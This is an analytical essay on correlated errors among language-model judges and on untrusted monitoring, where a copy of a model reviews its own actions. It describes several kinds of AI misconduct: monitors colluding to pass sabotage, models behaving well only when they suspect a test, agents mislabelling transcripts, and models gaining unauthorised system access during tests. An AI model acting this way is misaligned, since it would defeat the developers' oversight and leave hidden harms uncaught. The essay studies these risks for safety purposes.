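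The team used CAPA to test whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Scores rose with a model's similarity to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1-70B's. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

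Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but shared errors could produce much of it without any preference for similar models. A judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it correct whichever model gives it, and models similar to the judge give that answer more often. Kim and colleagues show this effect by using one model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and often overrated those from its own company the most. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

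Differences between models can also help in training. In weak-to-strong training, a small model (the teacher) labels examples from which a larger model (the student) learns, and the student can end up more accurate than the teacher. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more (a correlation of −0.85 with similarity, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). On some test questions, the teacher was right but a version of the student trained on the true answers was wrong. The student taught by the smaller model got 42% of these right, which suggests that it had learned something a copy of itself couldn't have taught it.

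That diversity seems to be shrinking. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. But all the data came from multiple-choice questions, and the team couldn't test whether similarity makes oversight worse, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

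### Panels of models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent judges a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

The panel's nine judges, drawn from seven model families, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. Nine identical copies would be equivalent to one. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of their errors may be reasonable, though, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, who were divided on many of the items.

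Averages over pairs can also hide mistakes that every model makes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs predicted. No vote among their answers could have solved those problems.

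### Does another model family help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged fixed claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews. They compared the models in pairs, which gave 498 combinations of pair and dataset.

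The team read each model's verdict in two ways. The output reading was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The other reading came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states to tell true claims from false ones. One type of probe, the mass-mean probe, uses the difference between the average hidden states for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression.

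When outputs and mass-mean probes were set to accept the same share of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for probes. Most of the improvement came from the chance term in the formula, p₁p₂, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes reduced false agreement because they were more accurate, and their errors were no more independent than those of the outputs.

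The table compares pairs within a family and across families.

| Probe | ρ, same family | ρ, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reliably lowered the correlation, but false agreement fell by less than a point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. This is partly because two families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, cross-family pairs had 0.9 points less false agreement with mass-mean probes and no advantage with logistic ones. The 0.9-point difference was no longer significant when the team compared only models of similar size.

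Choosing the pair of models with the least correlated errors could make false agreement more common. On the simple facts, that pair had 4.9% false agreement, while the best pair had 0.6%. On the questions about a passage, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The less correlated models were also less accurate, as in the last row of the worked example.

Newer commercial models show a similarly small family effect. For 15 of these models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across families on a mixture of easier tasks. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 within families and 0.38 across families.

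A copy still adds less than another model. In these experiments, "same family" means a relative with different weights. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, when the more accurate probe was wrong, the second model's probe disagreed with it about 40% of the time on average. An exact copy with the same probe would never have disagreed. Replacing a copy with any comparably accurate model therefore matters much more than whether that model is a relative.

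### A floor that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without that knowledge, by pairing each claim with its opposite so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one pair consists of the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72.

Each pair contains one true statement and one false one, so if two models each accept both statements, they have both accepted a false one, even if we don't know which it is. The share of pairs where this happens is the consistency floor. False agreement, the share of pairs where both models accept the false statement, can't be lower than this floor. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true statement in 6 of those 10, the floor is 6% and false agreement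 is 10%.

In the other four pairs, either at least one model contradicts itself or, worse, neither does. When both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as they would be if both were right. No check for contradictions can find these errors, which the researchers call shared flips.

The floor accounted for 71–98% of the outputs' false agreement, depending on the dataset, mainly because the models answered "Yes" too often. Correcting for this bias lowered the range to 30–78%. For probes, the range was 5–77%. With two exact copies, the floor is the rate at which one model contradicts itself, so a developer can compute it with a single model. But a low floor isn't reassuring, because a model that is consistently wrong has a floor of zero.

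The team also trained a classifier to find the false claims among those that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 on new ones. It did no better with both models' hidden states than with the better model's alone. Probes trained just to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90 on familiar datasets, another sign that accuracy helps more than adding a second model.

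### Checking a model's own answers

The main limit of these results is that the models judged fixed claims, not each other's outputs. Errors may correlate more on outputs because a model is likely to generate false claims that it would also rate as plausible, whereas a dataset may include false claims that look implausible to it.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on real answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh conversation, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that would accept half of comparable errors from other models would accept between 70% and 90% of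 its own.

Shared blind spots probably explain much of this. When a model solved the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it still gave the same or a compatible answer in 79% of cases, so the second attempt wasn't independent of the first.

The pattern isn't universal. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to spot, harder than its own, so they may have been difficult for any judge.

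*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found more benefit from using a checker from a different model family than the fixed-claim experiment did. It studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy a solver would gain by trying again until the checker accepted an answer. For example, if a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Solvers gained least when they checked their own answers, somewhat more when the checker was another model from the same family, and most when it came from a different family. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

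Part of the difference in gains arises because strong solvers have less room to improve. A solver that is already 90% accurate can gain at most 10 percentage points from checking itself, while the same checker can add much more when paired with weaker solvers. The link between similarity and accepting wrong answers doesn't depend on this limit. That link suggests that model family matters more for real solutions than for fixed claims.

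Checkers also helped more with Sudoku, logic and school mathematics than with factual questions. Someone can check a finished Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, without solving it, but checking a historical date requires knowing the date.

A developer can sometimes give the copy a different task from the original's. Jin and colleagues had a model produce a rival to the original answer and name a visual detail that would distinguish the two. The same model, with the same weights, then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and the original answer was kept only if the observation supported it. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the original answer.

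## Should a model be trusted to monitor a copy of itself?

A copy that accepts a wrong date because it learned the same wrong date makes an honest mistake. Developers also have to plan for a misaligned generator, one that pursues aims they did not intend and would reject. Such a model might deliberately plant a security hole in the company's software while doing the rest of its work well. A copy reviewing the software may notice the hole and approve the change anyway.

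A developer who uses untrusted monitoring takes that risk to get a more capable reviewer. The monitor reads a record of the generator's actions and rates how suspicious each one is. The developer then blocks the most suspicious actions or has a person review them. "Untrusted" means only that the developer can't rule out that the monitor is misaligned. The usual alternative is a trusted monitor, often an older or smaller model that the developer believes is too limited to deceive anyone.

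### The case for a copy

A weak monitor may not understand what a strong generator is doing. Suppose an AI agent rewrites 2,000 lines of encryption code, and one line makes the keys easier to guess. A small model can check that the code is tidy and passes its tests, but it may lack the knowledge of cryptography needed to detect the problem. A copy of the agent has the same knowledge as the agent. The developer also gets a better monitor every time it builds a better generator.

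Anthropic's experience with users' misuse of Claude suggests that a model's capability matters a great deal when it monitors itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, right after each answer, whether the conversation was potentially harmful. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), gives results for four model sizes. At the same false-positive rate, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. The extra question added less than 2% to the computation needed to produce the answers.

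These results support using a strong monitor, but not necessarily a copy, since an unrelated model of equal strength might do as well. They also concern harm by users. A model has no obvious reason to protect a user running a scam, so the results don't show how it would treat sabotage by a copy of itself.

### The case against

If training gave the generator a harmful aim, a copy with the same weights probably has that aim too. The copy might then collude, which *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) defines as a monitor recognising misbehaviour and reporting it as acceptable. This risk makes a copy least reliable when the generator is misaligned, which is the case that worries developers most and the only one in which there is sabotage to catch.

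The copies wouldn't have to communicate to collude. Two calculators of the same make give the same answer to a sum without exchanging messages, and two copies of a model respond alike to similar inputs for the same reason. A copy could also predict what the generator would want by considering what it would want in the generator's place. The monitor would then only have to approve the action. The monitors that Rivera and colleagues studied needed no signal from the generator.

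However, the generator has instructions to write software, while the monitor has instructions to look for sabotage. A model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, as Llama's librarian and pirate characters showed, so identical weights make a shared aim likely but don't guarantee it.

### Shared error, leniency or collusion?

A missed fault looks the same in a monitoring log whether the monitor shared the generator's error, was lenient or colluded, but the remedies differ. A better-informed monitor can catch a shared error, and a fresh conversation removes most self-attribution bias, but a colluding monitor could still pass the fault after either change. Khullar and colleagues note that self-attribution bias can have consequences similar to those of collusion in models that aren't scheming (secretly working towards an aim of their own).

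A developer could try to tell the three apart by planting equally difficult faults that vary in which model appears to have produced them and in whether they would advance the aim the developer suspects. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of faults the monitor would pass in each case.

| Cause of the misses | Own fault, helps the aim | Own fault, doesn't help | Other model's fault, helps the aim | Other model's fault, doesn't help |
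| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared error | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Leniency towards its own work | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Collusion | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

A monitor that doesn't understand a fault will miss it regardless of which model wrote it or what the fault achieves. A lenient monitor is less strict with its own work, including harmless mistakes that serve no purpose. A colluding monitor passes faults that serve a purpose it favors, and may pass another model's sabotage for the same reason. If it protects only its own copies, only the first of its four figures, the one for sabotage by those copies, would be high.

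The test is limited because the developer has to guess the aim before choosing suitable faults, and because a monitor that realises it is being tested might behave honestly only during the test. The causes can also occur together, which would make the pattern less clear.

The monitor's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence. In one set of cases, an AI adviser recommended the option that would undermine safety. Ordinary models approved 71–79% of these recommendations, which Rivera and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the cases. To avoid mistaking confusion for collusion, they counted an approval as collusion only if the monitor's reasoning had identified the sabotage. This check can't detect collusion by a monitor that recognises the sabotage but doesn't write that down.

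### What a copy needs in order to collude

A copy can collude only if it shares the generator's aim, realises that letting the fault through would serve that aim, and is willing to give a false verdict.

Whether the copy shares the generator's aim depends on how the generator is misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. The copy would share a pervasive aim but might not share a context-dependent one.

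Recent incidents look more like the context-dependent kind. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A monitor reading the record afterwards has a different narrow task, finding misconduct, and could gain nothing by letting the first model finish its exercise. A model that cares mainly about scoring well might even monitor honestly, if catching faults earns it a good score.

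But the same context could trigger misalignment in both copies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's document, points out that the trigger might be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it. A generator and a monitor could then behave well in every test and both be misaligned in real use. Anthropic thinks its current models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It also expects little harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment, but is less confident of that.

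A monitor can collude without knowing that a copy of itself produced the sabotage, so collusion is possible even though chat models are often bad at saying whether they wrote a text. The monitor only has to see that the sabotage would advance its aim. Skill at understanding code makes a copy attractive as a monitor, but it also makes it easier for the copy to see this.

The monitor may also need to judge whether it is being tested. If it suspects a test, it has a reason to report the fault. Anthropic's risk assessment lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This possibility makes a good test result less reassuring, but it matters much less for trusted monitors, because they are not trying to hide anything.

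In simulations described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that leading models acting as agents sometimes mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen later. This is some evidence that a model assigned to label conversations won't always do so truthfully when the labels affect later events. However, the scenarios were artificial and high-stakes, and mislabelling a transcript isn't the same as covering for a copy.

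Rivera and colleagues trained their monitors to collude, so their work shows that collusion is possible but not that it arises by itself. They also found that retraining a monitor on one kind of collusion reduced other kinds but didn't eliminate them.

Anthropic's main argument against worrying too much at present is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that is right, a colluding monitor would probably reveal the collusion eventually, perhaps in its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less true over time.

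### How much collusion is too much?

A simple calculation shows how the copy's skill trades off against its possible disloyalty. All the numbers are invented. Suppose an honest copy misses 5% of deliberate faults, while another monitor misses 20% and never colludes. Let c be the chance that the copy colludes, and assume that a colluding copy passes everything. The copy's overall miss rate is

c + (1 − c) × 0.05.

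This is below 20% only if

c < (0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.16.

So the copy is the better monitor as long as its chance of colluding is below about 16%. This break-even point would rise to about 37% if the other monitor missed 40% of faults, and fall to about 5% if it missed 10%. A developer whose only alternative is very weak could therefore tolerate quite a high chance of collusion.

The value of c in this formula must be the chance that the copy colludes given that the generator is misaligned, not the average chance over all models. Suppose a developer believes that 2% of models like its own are misaligned, and that copies of a misaligned model always collude. The average chance of collusion is then 2%, well below 16%. But the aligned 98% never attempt sabotage, so every deliberate fault the monitor has to catch comes from a misaligned generator, and c is 100%.

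The conditions for collusion offer a way to estimate that chance. If the copy of a misaligned generator shares its aim with probability 80%, recognises the opportunity with probability 50% given that it shares the aim, and then acts on it with probability 40%, c is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16.

These guesses put the result almost exactly at the break-even point, and nobody knows any of the three numbers well enough to say which side a real model falls on. A small change can reverse the answer. If the chance of acting is 60% instead of 40%, for example, c becomes 24% and the copy is the worse choice.

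Repeated attempts further weaken the case for using the copy. Suppose a misaligned generator must attempt sabotage three times, and catching it once is enough to stop it. If the other monitor's misses are independent, it misses all three attempts with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. An honest copy almost never misses all three, but a copy that colludes once will presumably collude every time. The break-even point then falls from 16% to about 0.8%. In practice, an honest monitor that misses one attempt is likely to miss similar ones, so the true figure would be between the two. This matters because Anthropic's case rests partly on repetition. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model would have to make so many attempts or plans before succeeding that the company would probably notice at least one.

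When most faults are accidental, a copy can miss fewer faults overall than the other monitor. If one fault in ten is sabotage and the copy always colludes on those, it misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5% of all faults, compared with the other monitor's 20%. A copy can therefore be a sensible choice for finding bugs but a poor one for finding sabotage, even in the same code. These averages treat every fault as equally harmful, though a successful sabotage might do far more damage than a bug.

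### Using both monitors

A developer can run both the copy and the other monitor, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. If the copy is honest and the two monitors' misses are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of faults. If the copy colludes, the other monitor still catches 80% of faults.

Correlation reduces the benefit in two ways. The monitors may tend to miss the same faults, and the false-agreement formula can describe this. With an error correlation of 0.3, the pair would miss 3.6% of faults instead of 1% when the copy is honest. The other monitor might also collude whenever the copy does, for example because it is a related model that acquired the same aim. The table compares these possibilities, again with invented numbers.

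| Chance that the copy colludes | Copy alone misses | Both miss, independent errors | Both miss, error correlation 0.3 | Both miss, if they always collude together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% | 1% | 3.6% | 1% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 11.8% | 50.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Correlated errors somewhat reduce the benefit of a second monitor, but shared disloyalty removes nearly all of it. With a 50% chance of collusion, the pair misses 11.8% of faults if only their honest errors are correlated, but 50.5% if they always collude together. When the threat is sabotage, a developer should care more about whether the second monitor could share the generator's aims than about whether it makes similar mistakes.

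Using both monitors takes more computing and produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, together they could flag up to 2%. A developer with a fixed number of human reviewers would then have to raise both thresholds, and would lose some of the gain from using both.

### What developers use

OpenAI uses the same model to write and review code, which suits the search for ordinary bugs. Anthropic uses older models from the same family to watch its most capable models for sabotage and other misconduct. According to its August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 monitor the company's internal AI use, and Opus 4.8 also reviews code changes. The report assessed Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable unreleased model called Model 2.

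Anthropic has thus accepted some gap in ability between monitor and generator. An older model also has practical advantages, since the company has had longer to observe it and it may be cheaper to run. But an older Claude model isn't independent of a newer one. Anthropic has found that flawed training environments, especially those that reward cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Two models trained in the same flawed environments could learn the same misaligned behaviour, so an older Claude model may be only somewhat less likely than a copy to share an aim with the model it monitors.

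Anthropic also uses Claude to investigate incidents after the fact. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million the search flagged. The review found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence about Claude's miss rate, because a reviewer that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. It is also weak evidence about loyalty, because the models in those incidents had been told they were in a simulation.

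Readings of a model's internal activity could help because they don't depend on a monitor's willingness to report what it has noticed. Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview included large-scale monitoring of internal activations during training. In August, it described direct inspection of the models' internal states as one of several techniques for finding out why the July incidents happened. In both cases, these readings supplemented evidence from the models' behaviour. If Anthropic relies on another Claude model to interpret the readings, part of the trust problem remains.

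People also have to act on a monitor's warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long.

Outsiders have had limited means of checking how well such a system works. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. With only the report, the reviewers could examine Anthropic's reasoning about its monitors but could not measure how often the monitors miss something.
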